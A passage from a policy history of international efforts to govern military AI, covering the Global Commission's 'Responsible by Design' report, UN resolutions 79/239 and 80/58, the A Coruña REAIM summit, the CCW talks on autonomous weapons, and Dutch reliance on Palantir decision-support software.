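GC REAIM published its findings in September 2025 as *Responsible by Design*. "Responsibility by design" means making a system comply with law and ethics from the start of its development, and organising the armed forces that use it accordingly, instead of relying on the last person in the chain to catch mistakes.

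The commissioners' main example is decision-support software, which can sift through intelligence and suggest targets to a commander. Human control can weaken even when a person still makes the decision, because people who consider a system reliable tend to accept its suggestions despite contrary evidence, a habit known as automation bias. A commander may then approve a strike without checking whether it is lawful. The software's first estimate of civilian casualties may also influence the commander's judgement after newer information has shown the estimate to be wrong. Officers who rely on such estimates for years may lose the ability to weigh civilian harm against military advantage unaided.

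These biases are often unconscious, so the commissioners argue that dealing with them while the system is in use is not enough. Designers have to anticipate them, for instance by building and testing features that help users understand a recommendation, and armed forces have to train people continuously. The commissioners were also less optimistic about the benefits than the states that endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, which had recognised that AI may help to protect civilians. They agreed that it might, for example by locating civilians or finding safe corridors, but found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm.

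They made five core recommendations:

- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, including detailed guidance on which uses are unlawful.
- Agree "at a legally binding level" that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
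- Establish a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society, starting with a yearly REAIM meeting and possibly moving into the UN.
- Create a central network of experts to help states that lack expertise of their own.

The nuclear recommendation is the boldest, but the commissioners soften it by suggesting that states could pursue it through either an international agreement or national policy declarations, which governments can usually withdraw at any time. A treaty looks unlikely because the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom all voted against the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause in 2024.

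Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented the report to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI the next day and launched the report again there, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They write that the launch helped keep REAIM active after the third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026.

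Disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, rather than cyber ambassador Ernst Noorman, was the Dutch diplomat who promoted the report at the UN that October. He appeared alongside Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament. According to her office's account, *Responsible by Design* (UNODA, 2025), she highlighted a red line against AI that selects and attacks targets autonomously, besides the core recommendations. In her *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (Nakamitsu, 2025), she recalled that AI was still relatively new to many states when the commission started.

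### The first UN resolution

By then the Netherlands and South Korea had taken military AI to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. In *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), the Dutch government said the aim was for all countries to discuss the subject more often and in more detail, as a foundation for international norms. It described the resolution as a result of the Call to Action. South Korea's delegate likewise said the two countries wanted to bring many more states into the discussion.

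Few African and Latin American states had endorsed REAIM's Hague Call to Action, but taking the issue to the UN helped close this gap almost immediately. Brazil, which had not endorsed the Call, was among the 22 sponsors of the October 2024 draft resolution, as were Kenya, Chile and the United States.

The main legal statement in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), as the General Assembly called resolution 79/239, is that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of a military AI system's life cycle. The Assembly lists eleven stages, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. A government therefore cannot treat the law as relevant only once soldiers are using a system. However, the phrase "matters governed by it" leaves open what the law requires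 at each stage. The rules on attacks, for instance, clearly apply to a strike, but it is less clear what they require of a programmer choosing training data years earlier.

The rest of the resolution mainly encouraged states to assess the implications of military AI, hold discussions and help developing countries. It also requested that the Secretary-General collect states' views and report back, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, which other UN talks already covered.

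The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft resolution on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

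Russia explained its objections in a paper for the Secretary-General's report. It argued that the idea of "responsible" AI rests on criteria unknown to international law, and that Western states were promoting it without general agreement. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already applied in full. Russia accepted that people must control weapons that use AI but wanted each state to decide how, and it rejected terms such as "traceability" and "explainability".

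Russia also called the REAIM summits non-inclusive and "destructive", and preferred to keep the discussion in GGE LAWS and the UN Disarmament Commission. The charge of exclusion was fair with regard to the summits, because the hosts had twice declined to invite Russia. It was a weaker argument against a General Assembly resolution, which Russia could negotiate and vote on like any other member state. GGE LAWS also suited Russia because it has a veto there.

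### The Secretary-General's report

António Guterres published his report, A/80/78, in June 2025. He had received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons the year before had drawn submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons.

States saw benefits in AI's speed, accuracy and efficiency in fields from logistics and cyber defence to peacekeeping. Some expected it to make fewer errors than people and help protect civilians. States also worried about losing control over the use of force, having less time for targeting decisions, escalating a conflict by mistake and widening the gap between technologically strong and weak states. Many considered the risks greatest where AI supports combat decisions. States generally wanted flexible rules that apply to particular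 uses of AI rather than to the technology itself.

Most wanted more dialogue leading towards some kind of regulation or governance framework, but they disagreed about where this dialogue should take place. Some feared that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the American declaration, could fragment the effort. Guterres recommended that states work towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also urged nuclear-armed states to agree that people, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

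### The second resolution and the American reversal

The Netherlands and South Korea responded with a second resolution, 80/58. It mainly added three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society. The UN disarmament office would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record, the Dutch delegate described this as a "step by step approach" without a fixed endpoint, because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies.

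The First Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The most important change was the American vote. The United States sponsored the first resolution under President Biden but opposed the second under President Trump. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American soldiers under centralised control. It said that trying to decide the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, though it welcomed talks outside the UN. Klare (2025),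 in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects this position to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The delegation greatly exaggerated what was in the resolution, which provided for three days of talks and a summary, at an estimated extra cost of less than $80,000. Its warning was more reasonable as a prediction, since the Dutch government openly hoped that such talks would eventually produce norms.

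Russia repeated its earlier objections and added that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. It also complained that the sponsors had left the structure of the talks and the status of any final report unclear. Belarus abstained because the text lacked clear definitions and because it preferred existing forums. Iran thought it was premature to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI.

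Some supporters also had reservations. The committee voted separately on the paragraph affirming that international law applies, with 144 states in favour and 12 abstaining. India (2025) abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution as a whole. It holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept human rights obligations there. India's vote for the resolution was still a gain for the Dutch approach, because India had not endorsed the Hague text.

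China almost certainly voted for the Dutch resolution. It was not among the states that opposed it or abstained, and it was present at the Assembly meeting, where it abstained on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons. By the end of 2025, China had therefore declined REAIM's latest declaration but supported the UN talks, while the United States had done the opposite. In 2023 Dutch ministers had presented the participation of both countries as the basis for effective rules, but neither forum now clearly had the support of both.

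### Parliament asks for norms again

Dutch MPs returned to the subject on 4 December 2024, between the committee's first vote and the Assembly's. Olger van Dijk of the centrist party NSC (not the Socialist Jasper van Dijk of the 2022 debate) and five other MPs proposed a motion on military AI. *Motie van het lid Olger van Dijk c.s* (Van Dijk, Van der Wal and colleagues, 2024) noted that armies were using more AI on the battlefield and that this raised more and more ethical dilemmas. It asked the government to keep playing a leading role in the international dialogue, to arrive at international norms "if possible", and to report back in 2025.

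The House adopted the motion, which demanded much less than the Koopmans motion of 2019. Van Dijk and his colleagues did not mention a treaty and took the existing REAIM summits as their starting point. The government could satisfy most of the request by continuing what it was already doing.

Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans and foreign minister David van Weel replied on 15 December 2025 that the Netherlands must not fall behind in military AI while the United States and China invested heavily, and that the defence ministry would therefore keep investing too. They were cautious about norms, saying that states' diverging interests limited the prospects for agreement and that the technology was hard to regulate because it changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses.

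According to the letter, the defence ministry was studying how armed forces could carry out the Global Commission's recommendations. In March 2025 the Netherlands had presented a model for responsible AI policy in defence organisations at a UN research institute's conference. Both ministries were taking part in regional meetings ahead of the next summit, and Spain had already held meetings in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi. The Netherlands had also offered to help Spain organise sessions and draft a final declaration that could gain broad support.

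The ministers correctly wrote that a large majority had adopted the second UN resolution, but did not mention that the United States had voted against it two weeks earlier. This made the prospects for norms look better than they were. They did list Dutch participation in the American declaration and in an American-led defence partnership on AI. The ministers promised "ambitious but achievable" steps towards international regulation without saying what form it should take, and expected the Geneva talks to decide the direction of any norms.

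## The A Coruña summit and the UN talks, 2026

Spain held the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, with the Netherlands and South Korea as co-hosts. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) that more than 1,500 people registered and more than 80 delegations came, some from international organisations. That made it smaller than the first two summits. The texts from The Hague and Seoul had mostly stated principles, which participants now wanted to turn into steps that a defence ministry could carry out.

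### The Pathways to Action

The summit's text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, has 28 points and is no more binding than its predecessors. The endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including companies, universities and civil society, to follow it. The longest part has nine points on what should happen inside each country.

In one of these points, the endorsers ask for legal reviews, in which a government checks whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon. Many states already have a treaty duty to do this, and the endorsers ask only that states meet their existing obligations. But they want the reviews to cover weapons and also "means, and methods of warfare" that rely on AI. This could include software that suggests targets, which a ministry might otherwise treat as ordinary office software.

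The endorsers are more specific about testing than they were in Seoul. They want armed forces to write testing requirements into their doctrine and purchasing rules, and to tie each system to the uses they have tested it for. An army that had tested a tank-spotting program only in open desert would then have no basis for relying on it in a city. The endorsers also want armed forces to have a way of reporting incidents and to keep audit trails, which are records of how they built, changed and used a system. These records would make it easier to trace a system's outputs, as recommended in the Blueprint for Action.

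Each state should also name a national focal point, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer". That person would coordinate between departments and serve as a contact for other governments. It is a small step, but outsiders could easily check whether a government has taken it, which is not true of most of the text's recommendations.

The endorsers write that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. In Seoul, they asked for "appropriate" human involvement without defining it. They now list factors that should determine what is appropriate, including the operational context, the system's function, and the training and fatigue of its users. They still set no minimum, so a commander under enough time pressure could argue that very little involvement was appropriate.

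The endorsers name "loss of control" as a risk, alongside miscalculation, bias and escalation. They also warn that AI may advance faster than assurance methods, the tests and analysis that give people grounds to trust a system. They mention artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, and "even" artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them. However, they don't say what an army should do if it can no longer test a system adequately. The text doesn't include the obvious rule, which is not to use the system. The endorsers instead support more research, including on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs.

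The international part consists mainly of voluntary confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the chance that one state misreads another. States could share their policies and legal review methods, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and set up crisis communications. These measures would be most valuable between rivals, but most of the governments that endorsed them are already on good terms. The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons, although the Blueprint included a clause on them.

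### Fewer endorsers

According to press reports from the close of the summit, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. That list opens with "As of today", so about ten governments probably joined after the summit ended. Even 45 is well below the 57 names on the Hague list and the 61 that South Korea announced.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only France and the United Kingdom did, compared with four in The Hague. China had already declined the Blueprint, but the American absence was a change. It fits the Trump administration's wider hostility to global rules on AI, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the American delegation had told the UN three months earlier that it welcomed talks outside the organisation. *AI in the Military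 Domain*, a Just Security analysis from the summer of 2026, describes Washington as less supportive of REAIM than before, but less opposed to it than to a UN role.

Four of the endorsers were African, the same number as in 2023, but only Morocco was on both lists. Ghana, Kenya and Senegal were new, while Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe were no longer on the list. REAIM may therefore be reaching new African governments without keeping the ones it had.

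### Brekelmans's case for practical rules

Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans spoke for the Netherlands at the ministers' round table. In February 2023, Hoekstra had told the first summit that AI had not yet reached the battlefield. *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026) begins with Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. He said that 117 drones had been trained with AI to recognise the bombers, and that they navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck.

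He then called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines "without proper human agency and control". He did not say how much control the Ukrainian operators had kept, and his account comes close to describing an autonomous weapon. He evidently admired the operation, but a rule that allowed it while forbidding what he considered unacceptable would have to be quite precise, and he did not offer one in the speech.

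Brekelmans made three requests. He said military AI has to be lawful, predictable and understandable so that soldiers, developers and other states can trust it. He wanted governments to build a network of expertise with companies, universities and civil society, as the Global Commission had recommended. He also said regulation "must be practical", given the obstacles he had described to parliament in December.

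Those obstacles are real, but knowing them doesn't settle which rules are practical, and a minister could cite them against almost any proposal. Brekelmans also said that REAIM was "growing stronger". As evidence, he cited the more than 50 countries that endorsed the Hague text and the more than 90 "participants" in Seoul. The second figure counts attendance, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the growth in support.

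The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advised all three host governments, was more guarded. Its director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that REAIM was at an inflection point. UNIDIR (2026) credits the summits with creating momentum but argues that the various efforts need to fit together as UN processes grow.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal talks provided for in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Just Security, delegates covered much the same issues as at the REAIM summits, but the main question was where states should discuss military AI in future.

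Most states wanted a new UN process open to every member. Many favoured an open-ended working group, the format in which diplomats had negotiated over cyberspace for years. Several warned that such a group would need a narrow task to be effective, such as agreeing confidence-building measures or working out how to design systems responsibly.

The United States did not attend. Earlier in the year it had also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which could then meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Russia attended and submitted a paper. It no longer objected to a dialogue on military AI, provided that the dialogue worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It repeated its objections to REAIM and again proposed the Disarmament Commission as the forum. Just Security described this proposal as perhaps mischievous, because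 the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally. China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies.

The voting rule matters more than the forum. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so a working group on that model could adopt recommendations over American or Russian objections, which would give both countries less reason to take part. Under a consensus rule, either could block any outcome, which might make them more willing to join. Just Security suggested that the sponsors could offer consensus for this reason, but the resulting group might include everyone and produce no results.

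Civil society groups also took part, and some wanted much more than a new forum. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) argues that human rights law applies to military AI in war as well as in peace, and that governments should not use "national security" as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation. The organisation wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It also wants a moratorium on using AI in decisions about force, including in decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. Until then, it says, companies should stop supplying such systems.

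Under the Pathways, armies should anticipate AI that they cannot adequately test, but they need not refrain from using it. A moratorium would address this weakness, but it has almost no chance of being adopted soon. Armies at war already depend on these systems, and even the Dutch government, which started REAIM, regards them as a military necessity.

### A longer UN dialogue and a summit in Kenya

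The Netherlands and South Korea, which had sponsored the earlier resolutions, had a timing problem. The First Committee would meet in October 2026, but states would not settle the future of GGE LAWS until November, and many governments wanted to know that outcome before committing to another process. Waiting would have meant a year's delay. Officials were also tired, since the UN had recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space, and even large countries struggled to staff them all.

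The committee did not wait, and on 30 October it adopted a resolution that provides for "structured dialogues" in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). The dialogues keep the subject on the UN's agenda for two more years, but they seem more modest than the working group that many states had favoured in June. SIPRI notes that states have yet to agree, either at the UN or in REAIM, on what these efforts should produce. They are due to discuss that in the dialogues.

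During the June talks, UNIDIR launched a more permanent body for the subject, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that in October UNIDIR announced a forum within the centre for people from every relevant sector, although Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Geiss said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre. The United States is thus helping to fund UN research on military AI while staying away from UN talks about it. These choices can be reconciled, since a research centre cannot adopt rules.

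Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last REAIM summit, but Kenya announced in Geneva in June that it would host a fourth, in Nairobi in April 2027. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation. Etyang (2026) reports in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* that Kenya will be the first host in Africa and in the Global South. Kenya is a natural choice because it hosted REAIM's regional meetings for Africa in 2024 and 2025.

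### Autonomous weapons under a Dutch chair

The Netherlands chaired GGE LAWS from 2024 to 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the disarmament ambassador who promoted the Global Commission's report in New York, took the chair in 2024. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament that the group aimed for consensus on elements of future agreements about autonomous weapons (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026). These elements were to be the building blocks of a possible treaty, and the group was due to finish them in September 2026. The 128 parties to the CCW would then decide at their review conference what to do next.

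Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The Netherlands was not among them, perhaps because it held the chair. Four of the seven (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the Pathways to Action in February. Critics had worried since 2023 that REAIM would draw governments away from a treaty, but it had not done so with these four.

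At the General Assembly, 163 states also backed a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The CCW works by consensus, so such a majority is not enough there.

The review conference ran from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. The parties agreed to continue talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding.

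Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who founded the campaigning Future of Life Institute, complained to the Associated Press that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A diplomat who attended was more hopeful, telling AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the new mandate was at least short.

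The Dutch preference for the CCW has produced little. The major military powers still took part, as the cabinet had wanted in 2022, but the consensus rule let a few of them hold back around 100 other countries. The Dutch chair could draft and persuade but could not overrule Russia. Still, the parties now have a deadline and a task that goes beyond discussion. If the supporters had negotiated a treaty elsewhere, it would probably have begun without the United States, Russia or Israel.

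### Lessons from cyber norms, and the role of companies

If a treaty is out of reach for now, states may look to their approach to cyberspace, where they agreed on voluntary norms and then worked to get governments to observe them. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR study published in September, Lopez Conte (2026) looks for lessons from that approach for future talks on military AI. She focuses on cooperation, accountability, confidence-building and areas where states' views converge.

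The comparison is attractive for the Netherlands, whose cyber ambassadors have spent a decade on those norms. Confidence-building measures probably transfer best to military AI. The Pathways already suggest directories of contact points, which officials can use to ask a rival about an incident caused by either a hacker or a malfunctioning drone.

Accountability is harder to carry over from cyber norms to military AI. The victim of a cyberattack can examine its own networks and publish what it finds, and the Dutch government has used such evidence to accuse China and Russia of breaking agreed norms. The victim of an air strike usually cannot tell whether software proposed the target, let alone whether an officer checked the proposal properly. That evidence is in the attacker's own records, so audit trails would help only if the attacking state kept them and was willing to share them. Every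 UN member has also endorsed the cyber norms, whereas only a minority support the most detailed texts on military AI.

Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun raise a different problem in SIPRI's essay. Private firms develop most military AI, so governments want them in the discussion. Blanchard and Bruun see clear advantages in this but warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules meant to govern them. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Officials who know less than a supplier may have to take its word on which safeguards are technically possible, and a safeguard the supplier calls impossible is then likely to be left out of the text.

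States have insisted that decisions should remain with them alone. SIPRI replies that having formal control over a decision does not make that decision independent. Governments need enough knowledge of their own to set the terms on which companies take part.

The warning applies directly to REAIM. The Pathways call on future hosts to strengthen links with industry and to work "jointly" on turning principles into guidance. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for responsible conduct by companies, on which Microsoft, Hitachi America and others had collaborated. There is a good case for consulting companies, since their design choices largely determine whether a system is reliable, and a code written without them might be unworkable. But companies that help write a voluntary code have an interest in keeping it voluntary and in having governments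 accept it in place of law.

### Decision support in the Dutch armed forces

The Dutch armed forces depend on a single company for some of this technology. State secretary for defence Derk Boswijk, who took part in the 2022 debate on autonomous weapons as an MP, wrote to parliament about AI decision-support systems on 29 June 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva talks. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), he calls these systems the backbone of every mission and an operational necessity, because processing large amounts of data very quickly gives an army a decisive lead. He adds that the American company Palantir dominates the market.

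His answer is a two-track policy. The main track is to develop a European system with other countries. Boswijk had spoken to his German and French colleagues, and officials were also talking to the United Kingdom and Norway. The ministry expects the basis of the system to work by mid-2028, after which it can gradually stop using Palantir. That schedule looks optimistic, because in June the ministry was still studying which European alternatives were mature enough and calculating the system's cost, and the partner countries had not yet agreed on a development plan.

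On the second track, the armed forces will keep using Palantir in the meantime, with three safeguards:

- Only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and the required security screening may access the network.
- All data stays under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud, inside the Netherlands.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as catalogue information and usage statistics.

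These measures protect the Netherlands against its supplier, although Boswijk presents them as the way to use Palantir "responsibly". They do not address automation bias, which had worried the Global Commission. The letter does not mention human control, international humanitarian law or REAIM. Boswijk was answering a question about dependence on Palantir, so the omission does not prove that the armed forces lack such safeguards. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had told parliament that May that the ministry was working on responsible procurement and would validate AI models before operational use, for instance in simulations. The armed forces were already using Palantir's software by then, but she said the ministry was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use.
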